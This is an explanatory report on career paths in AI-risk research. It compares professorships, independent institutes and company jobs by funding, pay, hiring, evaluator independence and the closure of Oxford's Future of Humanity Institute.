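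He also thought that a professor had more credibility, because a tenure-track post at a leading university carries more status than a research job at a company, and some academics regard employees of large technology firms as sell-outs. A professor can also speak more freely. Krueger expected that reducing the risk would take radical regulation and political campaigning, which companies were unlikely to support if their business was threatened. Tenure would make it hard to sack him for speaking out. He admitted that the choice also suited him, since he preferred managing, writing and giving talks to coding, and didn't want a boss.

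One reader disagreed about students, arguing that they can get general supervision from any good doctoral programme, so a researcher might do more for the field by publishing work that gives other people new problems to solve. If that researcher would work better and faster in a company, the early results could be worth more than anything a professor produced later. The same reader found the argument about credibility the most persuasive.

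Another reader pointed out that Krueger was comparing a job he already had with one he could probably get. For most people, a tenure-track post at a top-20 university is much harder to get than a research job at a company. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere in the world, and would have reconsidered academia if he couldn't get into roughly the top 100. A third reader replied that candidates could try for the academic post first, because the preparation for both is nearly the same.

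Some people with academic offers choose a company instead. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Rowan Zellers gives two reasons for turning down several universities: OpenAI was the best place to pursue the work, and San Francisco was a good place for a couple to live.

Krueger's arguments are weaker against independent institutes. An institute with no ties to AI companies can criticise them as freely as a professor can, and many institutes now train junior researchers through fellowships. A professor's remaining advantages are the power to award doctorates, the status of the title and, eventually, tenure.

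### Does the payoff come too late?

A professor's students take years to train, so the case for academia depends on AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Krueger thought academia would look like a clear win within five to ten years. In reply to a reader's question, he agreed that the figure should be 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a doctorate. He also thought that if very powerful AI arrived sooner than that, humanity's chances would be poor whatever researchers did, so they should focus on futures where they had more time to make a difference.

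After Krueger repeated this argument in 2022, a reader replied that it supported the opposite conclusion. If the field keeps growing, far more people will eventually work on the problem if there are 20 years left than if there are five, so each person's contribution matters more if time is short. The reader suggested reducing the value of delayed work by a factor of perhaps ten per decade, and another reader guessed three to five. At a factor of ten, a researcher who starts in five years counts for about a third of one who starts today, so Krueger's ten students would count for about three. That is still a good use of one professor's time if most of the students would not have joined the field without him.

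The objection has become stronger since then, partly because of Krueger's own forecasts. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody acted to prevent it. By the figures he accepted in 2021, a doctorate started in 2026 would become a clear win between 2036 and 2041. He could answer that the world should slow AI development, which would give students time to finish, and he did ask the committee for an international pause. But students would gain that time only if someone won the argument for slowing down, which a new doctoral student is badly placed to do.

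Since 2021, Krueger has worked partly outside the university. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of the UK's AI Security Institute. The same year he initiated a one-sentence public statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He then left Cambridge for the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute in the city (MATS, *David Krueger*). In 2025 he received a research chair funded by Canada's national AI programme (CIFAR, *David Krueger*).

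Also in 2025, Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In its funding proposal, *Evitable*, he planned media campaigns to turn the American midterm elections into a "referendum" on continuing to develop the most advanced AI. He is on leave from his university post for 2026 and is not taking new students.

This supports his argument about credibility, because he campaigns as a professor and the proposal for Evitable cites his record. It gives less support to his main argument, about students, because he stopped recruiting them and went to work full time on advocacy when he came to think that time was short. His university post let him do this without giving up his job, though.

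### Teaching, appointment panels and slow hiring

Most professors have to teach. After a year at Cambridge, Krueger reported that teaching had taken less time than he expected but marking and other duties had taken more, and that there were more administrative headaches. Zhong spent part of the summer of 2025 building computer-marked assignments for an introductory AI course, hoping to save time later.

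Defenders of teaching reply that professors find their future researchers through it. LaCroix also found that how much philosophers had taught by their first permanent job explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much they had published. This suggests that teaching may not reduce research as much as people fear, although it is weak evidence about the heavier duties that come afterwards. People who want to avoid teaching can look for a research post off the tenure track. Krueger noted that some of these posts at Cambridge let their holders supervise students and run a group, but with less prestige and job security.

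Appointment panels are a bigger obstacle for people whose work crosses disciplines. A department usually hires someone to teach its own subject and asks specialists in that subject to judge the candidates. An applicant with one paper in a law journal, one at a machine-learning conference and one in moral philosophy may look to each of the three departments like someone with a single relevant publication. For years the topic itself was also an obstacle. Krueger told the Canadian committee that AI researchers had treated human extinction as taboo and feared that talking about it would harm their careers.

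The usual defence of disciplinary standards is that they catch mistakes. Krueger argued in 2022 that work that meets academic standards is much more valuable, because other machine-learning researchers can build on it and because it is otherwise hard to tell whether anyone is making progress. He also observed that leading conferences were accepting more AI safety papers. Another researcher had often heard that certain topics were unpublishable and had rarely found this true, though authors had to work harder to explain and justify their claims. The same researcher thought computer science was still too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work, so the complaint about panels is partly right.

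Hiring is slow as well. American departments typically advertise in the autumn, interview in the winter and expect the new professor to start the following autumn. An independent institute can sometimes fill a post in a couple of months. A slow search is easier to justify for a job that may last 30 years than for a two-year research post, but university institutes often have to follow similar personnel rules for both.

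### Who pays the overhead?

Overhead can stop a university from accepting money that an independent institute would accept. Suppose a professor needs $500,000 for the direct costs of a project, such as salaries, travel and computing. If the university's overhead rate is 55 per cent, it adds $275,000, for a total of $775,000. A foundation that pays only 10 per cent overhead would give $550,000. The university must then find the remaining $225,000 elsewhere or refuse the grant.

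In practice the gap is often smaller. American universities leave some items, such as large equipment, out of the calculation, and many accept low rates from foundations for work they want to host. Some funders also let a university include rent or a project manager in the direct costs. A professor may still spend weeks obtaining an exception.

Universities reply that overhead also pays for libraries, ethics reviews and computer security, which is a fair answer to anyone who calls it waste. It is less convincing to a philosopher who needs only a desk and a laptop, because the same rate also helps to pay for laboratories.

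### The gap in computing power

AI companies have far more computing power than universities. In 2025 the AI company xAI had about 200,000 specialised AI chips at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, opened at the University of Bristol that summer with 5,448. Researchers from across Britain share the Bristol machine, and a project that won 1 per cent of it would have 54 chips.

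A university group therefore cannot train a model of the size that companies sell, or repeat a company's training with one safety measure changed. One reader of Krueger's 2021 post wrote that companies were already producing almost all the important research on language models, and that a safety-minded professor might end up contributing only through students who left to join those companies.

Krueger suggested working with companies or pressing governments for large sums. He was also more optimistic than most people about "toy problems", small experiments that stand in for large ones, and thought that scaling laws could help. Scaling laws let researchers predict how a large model will perform from measurements on smaller ones, but they work best for broad measures of performance. A dangerous behaviour that appears only in very capable models might not show up in the small experiments.

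Several schemes reduce the gap:

- The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation has led since January 2024, gives American researchers computing time, data and access to models from public bodies and companies.
- Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, offers free computing time to researchers who apply successfully.
- The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in Boston, lets academics run experiments remotely on the internal workings of large models whose developers have released them.
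- OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside researchers free credits for using their models. OpenAI's scheme has offered up to $1,000 a project, which buys a lot of test questions but not a training run.

Access to a model through a company's website or programming interface is enough for many studies of its behaviour, but it does not let a researcher inspect or retrain the model, and the company can change the terms. Krueger wondered in 2022 whether junior employees at AI companies were much better off, given how awkward large models were to work with. Someone with knowledge of DeepMind replied that colleagues there had already solved most of the common difficulties, but agreed that retraining was very expensive even inside the company.

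### Cuts, hiring freezes and visas

In 2025 the federal government tried to cut the overhead it pays American universities on research grants. In February the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, announced that it would pay no more than 15 per cent overhead. The National Science Foundation, which supports much of academic computer science, adopted the same limit for new university grants in May. Federal courts blocked both policies. At 15 per cent, the $500,000 project would have brought in $575,000, which is $200,000 less than at the full rate.

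The government argued that universities already accepted low overhead rates from private foundations. Universities answered that foundation grants are a small part of their research income, and that they can afford to accept these grants only because other funders pay closer to the full cost. If so, a lasting federal cap on overhead would also make it harder for universities to take philanthropic money for work on existential risk.

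The National Science Foundation also cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants in the spring of 2025, and the White House asked Congress to reduce the agency's budget by more than half for 2026. Congress rejected most of that cut, but some universities had already acted by then. Harvard, for example, paused hiring of academics and other staff in March 2025.

In the computer science departments that the Taulbee survey follows from year to year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 per cent in 2025 and the number of full professors by 5.4 per cent. Some of them must have retired or joined companies, so the cuts probably explain only part of the decline. New doctoral enrolments fell by 15 per cent. Lack of interest is an unlikely cause, since the Computing Research Association also found that applications from abroad had risen by 88 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Departments expected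 to increase their hiring of assistant professors by about 11.5 per cent the following year, although their budgets may not allow it.

Visa rules matter because about 64 per cent of new computer science doctoral students in the survey came from abroad. The State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for about three weeks in May and June 2025, when many of these students would normally book. In September President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new H-1B petitions for skilled workers outside the country. American universities often use this visa for foreign professors and postdocs. Government guidance generally exempted people who changed from a student visa while in the United States. The fee could therefore make a postdoc from Cambridge much more expensive to hire than an equally good foreign graduate of Berkeley. An independent institute that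 sponsored the same person would face the same fee.

British universities depend on fees from overseas students to subsidise research, and inflation has eroded much of the value of domestic tuition fees. In May 2025 England's regulator reported that 43 per cent of institutions expected a deficit for that academic year. Cardiff University proposed cutting 400 academic jobs, and Edinburgh set out to save £140 million. The government also decided that most overseas graduates who apply for a post-study work visa from January 2027 will get 18 months instead of two years. People with doctorates will still get three years, and ministers set up a £54 million fund to attract researchers from abroad.

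## What does an independent institute give a researcher, and what does it ask in return?

Independent institutes usually pay more than universities pay their postdocs, and most of their researchers don't teach. But they can't offer tenure, and many of their contracts last only one or two years. They also vary widely in size, from one with a single researcher to one that employs its own lawyer.

### Three institutes, from one person to forty

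GCRI has always been very small. In 2018 it had about 1.5 full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000, according to the *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*. In 2021 the budget was about $400,000, according to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), and the core team reached its peak of five. The founders designed the institute for remote work. McKenna Fitzgerald joined in 2020 as project manager and research assistant, led a survey of projects trying to build human-level AI, ran the programme for newcomers and became deputy director within two years.

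When Tony Barrett left in late 2024, Seth Baum became the only member of GCRI's core team. In his annual letter, Baum took full responsibility for its size and wrote that he had considered disbanding it. He thought the field preferred work on single risks to GCRI's work across all of them, but he also thought he could have done much more. He spent much of his time that year making GCRI more successful as an organisation, including "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago".

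FAR.AI, a medium-sized institute, had 15 researchers at the start of 2026. It also runs a shared office in Berkeley and a series of research workshops, which it planned to expand from two a year to three (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). An institute of this size therefore needs non-research staff to book venues, manage the building and report to funders.

GovAI is larger still, growing from about 30 full-time staff at the start of 2025 to 40 at the end, with six more due in January, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its research team grew by six people that year, but it also named 11 new operations staff, including two hiring specialists, four executive assistants and a general counsel. GovAI expects the larger operations team to let it add up to 30 more people in the coming years.

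GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60 per cent went on staff, 20 per cent on premises and equipment, and 20 per cent on contractors, events and travel.

Larger institutes spend much more per person. GCRI spent about $93,000 per full-time worker in 2018. GovAI spent roughly $340,000 per staff member in 2025, when it averaged about 35 staff, although its spending also covered 81 short-term fellows and fitting out a new London office. GCRI's figure is a little low because one underpaid director can do a lot of unpaid administration.

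Fundraising also takes a larger share of a small institute's working time. If a director spends one day a week on it, that is 13 per cent of the working time at an institute with 1.5 workers, but 0.5 per cent at one with 40. A large institute must raise more money, but a $5 million application doesn't take 50 times as long to write as one for $100,000.

### How institutes hire

Small institutes often hire people they already know. Andrea Owe first worked with GCRI as an intern in 2018, did contract work on AI ethics in 2020 and became a full-time research associate in 2021, once GCRI had the money. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, ran a summer fellowship in 2025 and hired one of the participants (Center on Long-Term Risk (2025)). Short-term work is a cheap way for an institute to find out whether someone is good at the job, but it favours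 people who can afford to start without a longer contract.

Larger institutes have more formal hiring procedures. For a one-year research post at GovAI, *Research Scholar* (2025) lists a written application, a paid work test, two interviews and reference checks. METR's *Careers* describes coding tests, take-home work and usually about two days of paid work in the office. People who are good at the work but have published little have a better chance with these tests than with a university panel, which relies mainly on publications and references.

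GovAI has no educational requirements for the post, though it says the most promising candidates usually have a graduate degree or relevant experience. Applicants without a doctorate compete with many who have one. Even GovAI's three-month fellowships accepted fewer than one in 200 applications in 2025, taking 81 fellows from 18,000 applications.

### Who chooses the questions?

The director and the funders choose most of the projects at a small institute. GCRI's purpose is to study all global catastrophic risks and how they interact, but all nine publications it reported in 2021 were about AI, because a donor, Gordon Irlam, was paying for AI work.

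Since 2025 Baum has spent much of his time on American democracy. Alarmed by the 2024 election, he began a series of articles on subjects such as public participation and political organising. He says the research led him to the uncomfortable conclusion that experts like him had weakened democracy by advising officials and leaving citizens out. Few universities would let a risk analyst move into political science so quickly, and a larger institute would have had to consider its other staff. Baum had nobody else's salary to cover, so he could probably afford to study something that fewer funders wanted.

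At GovAI, senior researchers lead teams on subjects such as risk management and the economics of AI. Research scholars, who are appointed for one year, have more freedom. They can write papers, advise officials, organise events or start a new organisation, and they meet a supervisor every week or two. GovAI has also lent staff to the British government and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

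Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, makes no policy recommendations. A researcher there can study how a proposed law would affect AI developers, but would have to work elsewhere to campaign for it. To decide which outside contracts to take, Epoch considers whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether Epoch will learn something, and whether Epoch can publish the results.

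Junior staff at conventional think tanks have less choice. 80,000 Hours warns that most think tanks already have a political position, and that new analysts have little say over their topics. A doctoral student with an easy-going supervisor might well have more freedom than a junior analyst.

### Runway and the length of a contract

Suppose an institute has $1.5 million in reserve and spends $125,000 a month. If all its income stops, the reserve lasts 12 months. If it loses only one funder, which was paying for 60 per cent of its spending, the others still provide $50,000 a month. The reserve then has to cover the remaining $75,000, and lasts 20 months. The general rule is:

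runway in months = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

A careful director would hold back part of the reserve. Setting aside $375,000 for notice periods, redundancy pay and the end of a lease would reduce the 12 months to nine and the 20 months to 15. If the institute that lost its main funder cut its spending early to $100,000 a month, the gap would shrink to $50,000 and the full reserve would last 30 months. Growth makes the same reserve run out sooner. At GovAI's 2025 rate of spending, about $1 million a month, $1.5 million would last around six weeks.

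An institute with enough money for 12 months can sign a three-year contract, but it will have to raise more to honour the contract. At the end of 2021, GCRI had enough reserves to operate until the beginning of 2023. It delayed hiring while it adjusted to a colleague's departure and waited to see how much it could raise. FAR.AI says that having several funders lets it offer "competitive, long-term positions". But most of its recent money appears to come from a single three-year grant, so "long-term" may mean about three years.

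GovAI's research scholars get non-renewable 12-month contracts, although they can apply for a longer post. GovAI (2026) advertised two-year contracts, with the possibility of renewal, for its research fellows, who are more experienced. These terms are about as short as a university postdoc's. In both cases, people may start looking for their next job after six months.

In its older profile, 80,000 Hours judged think-tank jobs "reasonably secure" on balance, even though some think tanks are often unsure of their future funding. Most of the think tanks it lists are large and long established, such as Brookings and RAND, so its judgement may not apply to an institute of five people. GCRI went from five core staff to one in about two years, though at least two of those who left, Barrett and the communications director Robert de Neufville, chose to go.

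### What the jobs pay

Two British universities advertised research posts in this field in the spring of 2026. The post at Cambridge's centre involved helping to connect researchers with civil servants (CSER, *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)*, 2026), and the Oxford post was for a postdoc to study AI risk (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk*, 2026).

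Independent institutes offered higher pay. GovAI raised the top of its London range from £95,000 in 2025 to £103,500 in 2026 (*Research Scholar*, 2026), and its *Research Fellow* (2026) lists the pay for a more senior post. The Institute for Law & AI's *(Senior) Research Scholar* (2026) advertised a post for specialists in EU law. METR offered the highest pay, for engineers to test AI models (*Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*).

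The table converts pounds at $1.33, the rate implied by GovAI's 2025 advertisement. The rows marked "typical" are rough ranges, not single advertisements.

| Post | Yearly pay | In dollars | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER research associate | £37,694 to £46,049 | $50,000 to $61,000 | Fixed term |
| Oxford postdoc in AI and risk | £49,119 to £58,265 | $65,000 to $77,000 | 2 years |
| GovAI research scholar, London | £75,000 to £103,500 | $100,000 to $138,000 | 1 year |
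| Institute for Law & AI research scholar | In dollars | $100,000 to $175,000 | 1 year |
| GovAI research fellow | In dollars | $134,500 to $170,000 | 2 years, renewable |
| US assistant professor of computer science (typical) | In dollars | $100,000 to $150,000 for nine months | Tenure track |
| METR evaluation engineer | In dollars | $286,000 to $503,000 | Not stated |
| Safety researcher at a leading AI company (typical) | In dollars | $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares | No fixed end |

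A new research scholar at GovAI earns at least £16,000 more than the top salary for the Oxford postdoc. Higher rents in London offset some of the difference, and British universities usually offer a better pension. Professors in the United States can often add up to three months' pay from research grants. Assistant professors of philosophy usually earn less than those in computer science.

80,000 Hours found that think tanks paid a bit more than universities but far less than the private sector. The policy institutes in the table still pay a bit more than universities. METR, however, does not pay far less than the private sector. One of its older advertisements offered $158,000 to $276,000 (METR), and a later one for researchers offered $250,000 to $450,000 (METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*). METR now describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies.

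An independent institute can't match the shares that AI companies offer. A safety researcher who joined Anthropic several years before its stock-market listing may have shares worth far more than all of their salary. Philosophers and policy researchers are less likely to get such an offer, so they usually compare an institute with a postdoc, and the institute generally pays better.

### Why choose an institute?

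When the research group AI Impacts was recruiting, its founder, Katja Grace, wrote a case for working there. The group keeps an online library of best guesses about the future of AI, in which answers to small questions support answers to bigger ones. One big question is whether AI progress will jump suddenly at around the human level. To help answer it, researchers asked how often other technologies had made sudden jumps, and one researcher looked at whether penicillin had caused a sudden change in syphilis trends.

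In *Why work at AI Impacts?*, Grace (2022) argued that AI might plausibly threaten humanity's survival, and that an extra person could do more good by improving people's understanding of the situation than by adding to technical or policy work. If the risk turned out to be small, showing this would also be useful, because people could move to other problems. She presented this as her own view of the best place for her to work.

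Grace's argument is a good one for the research, but a weaker one for the institute. A university could in principle employ someone to study penicillin and syphilis for what they reveal about AI, though it would be hard to get such cross-disciplinary work past an appointment panel. Her argument also depends on someone using the answers. AI Impacts has had some success here, since its surveys of AI researchers' forecasts are widely cited. But people who expect very powerful AI within a few years may prefer to work on safeguards now.

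Institutes can also promote people quickly. John Halstead was a one-year scholar at GovAI before moving to a more permanent post, and by its 2025 report he was leading the team that studies how people might misuse AI. His earlier experience of running research teams must have helped. In a university, a researcher on a fixed-term contract would usually have to win a new post, often in another city, to lead a group.

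Colleagues at an institute generally share its purpose, so a researcher there doesn't have to persuade them that human extinction is a respectable subject, as David Krueger had to during his doctorate. But people who chose the same mission may also share the same blind spots. An economist in a university department will hear from colleagues who think existential-risk research is misguided, and some of them may be right.

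### Training and credentials

A young institute may have few experienced people to learn from. In 2025, GovAI supported three groups of fellows, averaging 27 people each, and 15 research scholars, while its research team grew from 11 to 17. It partly solves this problem by finding supervisors and mentors outside its staff. At GCRI, a newcomer can get advice from Baum and his network of collaborators, but has no senior colleague in the next office.

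Someone who spends three years writing policy reports may also find it harder to return to a university. 80,000 Hours says think-tank analysts can publish with established scholars and get good references for a doctorate, but it doesn't recommend the route to people who are already sure they want an academic career and can get into a good programme. It adds that people often have to leave a think tank to be promoted, and that the most prestigious think tanks require a doctorate for senior posts.

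GovAI's figures are more encouraging for people who want to stay in the field. About 60 per cent of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are studying, holding temporary posts or working on something else. GovAI picks its fellows from an enormous pool, and the figures don't show how many of the 60 per cent would have found such a job anyway. They are also little guide to how an employer outside the field would regard the experience.

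The results of policy work are hard to see, too. According to 80,000 Hours, a think-tank researcher could spend a whole career without being able to identify a single policy they changed. Academics have the same problem, but they can point to their papers when they apply for their next job.

### When leaders leave or change their minds

At a small institute, one resignation can change everyone's job. At the start of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk replaced its executive director, Jesse Clifton, with a managing director and a research director. The research director left in August. During the year the institute also decided to focus mainly on how undesirable personalities emerge in language models and how AI systems might avoid catastrophic conflict. It kept going and made a new hire, but anyone who had joined to work with a particular director would have had a difficult year.

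MIRI made a bigger change in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. For most of its history it had employed mathematicians and computer scientists to work on the theory of how to make a very capable AI safe. Its team working on the mathematical foundations of AI agents left later that year. MIRI has since hired people for its new work, including research on how governments could verify a halt to AI development.

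A tenured mathematician would have kept their job if their colleagues had changed their minds in this way. But MIRI had good reason to act on its conclusion, because continuing to pay for research that its leaders expected to fail would have wasted donors' money. Institutes can change direction faster than universities partly because their researchers have less job security.

Other institutes have changed more gently. The Legal Priorities Project, which studied how law could protect future generations, narrowed its focus and became the Institute for Law & AI. Ought, a non-profit that worked on using AI to improve reasoning, turned its AI research assistant, Elicit, into a separate company in 2023. A researcher might be happy to accept either change. But someone hired to study pandemics or nuclear war would have a harder time at an institute that decided to work only on AI.

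### New work for evaluators

Governments and AI companies are creating demand for outsiders who can check whether AI models are safe. In 2026 Illinois adopted an audit requirement for AI developers, and California provided for a registry of auditors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

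METR is an obvious candidate for this work. It has tested models for the leading companies since 2022, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, and its staff have since looked for weaknesses from inside a company. In 2026 it spent three months on an industry-wide risk assessment. But METR acknowledged in its advertisement that it did not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed needed for a formal role in regulation.

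Other institutes are preparing to contribute. GovAI planned research in 2026 on how to audit AI developers, and FAR.AI wanted its new governance team to find ways to verify companies' safety claims. Auditing would create jobs for engineers, lawyers and project managers as well as researchers. The smallest institutes would struggle to do it, because an auditor needs secure computers, legal advice and enough staff to meet a deadline when someone is ill.

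Fees for legally required audits could give an institute that now depends on grants a steadier income. But an auditor that earned 60 per cent of its income from one AI company would be in the same position as the institute in the runway example. If the company took its business elsewhere, the auditor would have 20 months to replace the money, and its managers would know this when they wrote their findings.

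### Can a paid evaluator stay independent?

GovAI could face a conflict of interest because it advises AI companies on their safety policies. It would be a poor choice to audit a policy that it had helped to write. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen faced a more serious version of this problem. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and American law now restricts the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit.

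Changing who pays can help. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own. For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Measuring pollution is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model would deceive its developers.

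METR has avoided the most direct conflict of interest by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on the companies for access. An evaluator who works inside a company can learn far more than one who tests the finished product, but the company may decide what they see and what they can publish. Evaluators who hope to be hired by the company also have a reason to soften their criticism.

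A contract can restrict what an institute tells people, as happened at Epoch AI. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch did not reveal the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a new model's results on the test. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. Epoch said its agreement had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have negotiated harder to be open. It now promises to disclose sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to its data.

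Epoch also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It explains that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for an institute that collects data, but it would be a serious conflict of interest for an auditor whose report could move those share prices.

An evaluator would be most likely to stay independent if a regulator chose it, a common fund paid it a fixed fee, and its contract guaranteed a right to publish. Voluntary pledges are weaker, because a company can withdraw its invitation after an unwelcome report. Embedded evaluators could still find problems that outsiders would miss, so an institute might reasonably accept the work on those terms if it had enough other income to give it up.

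However, its researchers would lose some freedom. They would have to audit whatever the law or the contract specifies, finish by a fixed date, and perhaps run the same tests on every new model. Someone who joined an institute to choose their own questions might find that most of them now depend on a company's release schedule.

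## What happened to the existential-risk institutes set up inside universities?

Two of the best-known university institutes in this field, both at Oxford, have closed. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shut in April 2024 after 19 years, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in July 2025 after seven. FHI had never managed to spend much of its largest grant, so it did not close for lack of money. The centres at Cambridge and Berkeley are still open, so universities can house this kind of work under some conditions.

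### Where FHI's money came from

In 2005 James Martin, a technology entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher there, asked the development office to put some of it towards research on humanity's long-term prospects. He got enough to pay a few people for three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In its early years FHI employed only three researchers besides Bostrom. They didn't have to teach, but their contracts were temporary.

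Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, lists the institute's main sources of income in his history.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift created | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2012–2014 | A private donor, for the same work | £225,000 |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
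| Before 2016 | Other private donors | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Up to 2016, the Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave about £4.4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. Sandberg puts their shares at 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Since these add up to 100, they must exclude research grants, such as the European Union's funding for the human enhancement project.

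Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were putting their whole industry at risk by relying on the same few catastrophe models. In 2015, FHI and the company finished developing a way to score that risk. Sandberg considered the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was about three times that £4.4 million. It was the largest donation that the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's home in the university, had ever received. If each member of staff cost £80,000 a year, the grant alone could have paid 40 people for about four years. But Sandberg says that much of it went unspent, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring at all.

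### Forty people on short contracts

FHI's staff peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. Researchers could set up their own teams and run them with little supervision, and the AI governance team eventually became the largest.

Most newcomers had contracts of two or three years, a policy Sandberg defends. He says dismissing someone at Oxford is practically impossible, so a short contract was the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of those hired were offered an extension. He also thinks short contracts attracted people who loved the work and put off careerists. Such contracts would also have put off many people with children, a mortgage or a permanent job elsewhere, including experienced academics whom FHI could have used.

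The policy also created a lot of paperwork. With 40 staff on contracts averaging two and a half years, about 16 contracts would end each year, each needing an extension or a replacement. A philosophy faculty that mostly hires people for decades is unlikely to have enough administrators for that, so FHI's preferred way of hiring probably added to the delays it complained about.

Sandberg says it was nearly impossible for FHI to hire a senior researcher whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The rules also made it difficult to hire anyone without conventional academic credentials, such as a postdoc at an elite university. He says this sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. FHI also had to keep salaries within Oxford's pay scales, even if its donors were willing to pay more.

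Spending money was slow as well. It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's administrators jokingly made reading and writing that many emails a unit of work, "the Oxford". At two minutes per email, one Oxford would take more than ten hours.

Delays like these could stop a project. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a COVID-19 forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to expand it to warn the whole world of a second wave, and a philanthropist offered to pay. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. An independent institute could probably have signed a contract with the engineers within days.

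### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the faculty meant to throttle the institute. Nobody from the faculty has confirmed this, but a hiring freeze was bound to shrink FHI quickly. If all 40 staff had short contracts and 30 per cent received extensions, only about 12 would remain after three years, even if nobody was dismissed. The actual decline was less steady, because some senior researchers stayed for many years and FHI sometimes negotiated an exception. By June 2022 it had as many staff as in 2017.

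FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but had "set us back administratively by about a year".

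Much of FHI's administration depended on a few people working long hours. Tanya Singh, who ran operations, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. After she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also found it could no longer update its own website.

The institute's reputation suffered too. In 2022 some of its staff were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to work on humanity's long-term future. His business collapsed late that year, and he turned out to have defrauded his customers. Bostrom knew that a critic was about to reveal an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, so in January 2023 he published it himself. In it he had used a racial slur and called Black people less intelligent than white people. He apologised, but some of his staff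 disapproved of the apology. The university suspended him for several months while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

These scandals can't have caused the freeze, which began two years earlier. They may have driven away allies when FHI needed them, though Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

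To save the institute, senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They also considered leaving the university, but many valued the connection with Oxford. None of these plans succeeded, and some staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics. In March 2024, a university IT worker came to ask the researcher Lewis Hammond for his computer back, which is how Hammond learned that FHI was closing.

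### The faculty's side

The Faculty of Philosophy has never published its reasons. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson thanked the institute for its contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue its work. The university told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the decision was difficult but gave no further explanation. Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

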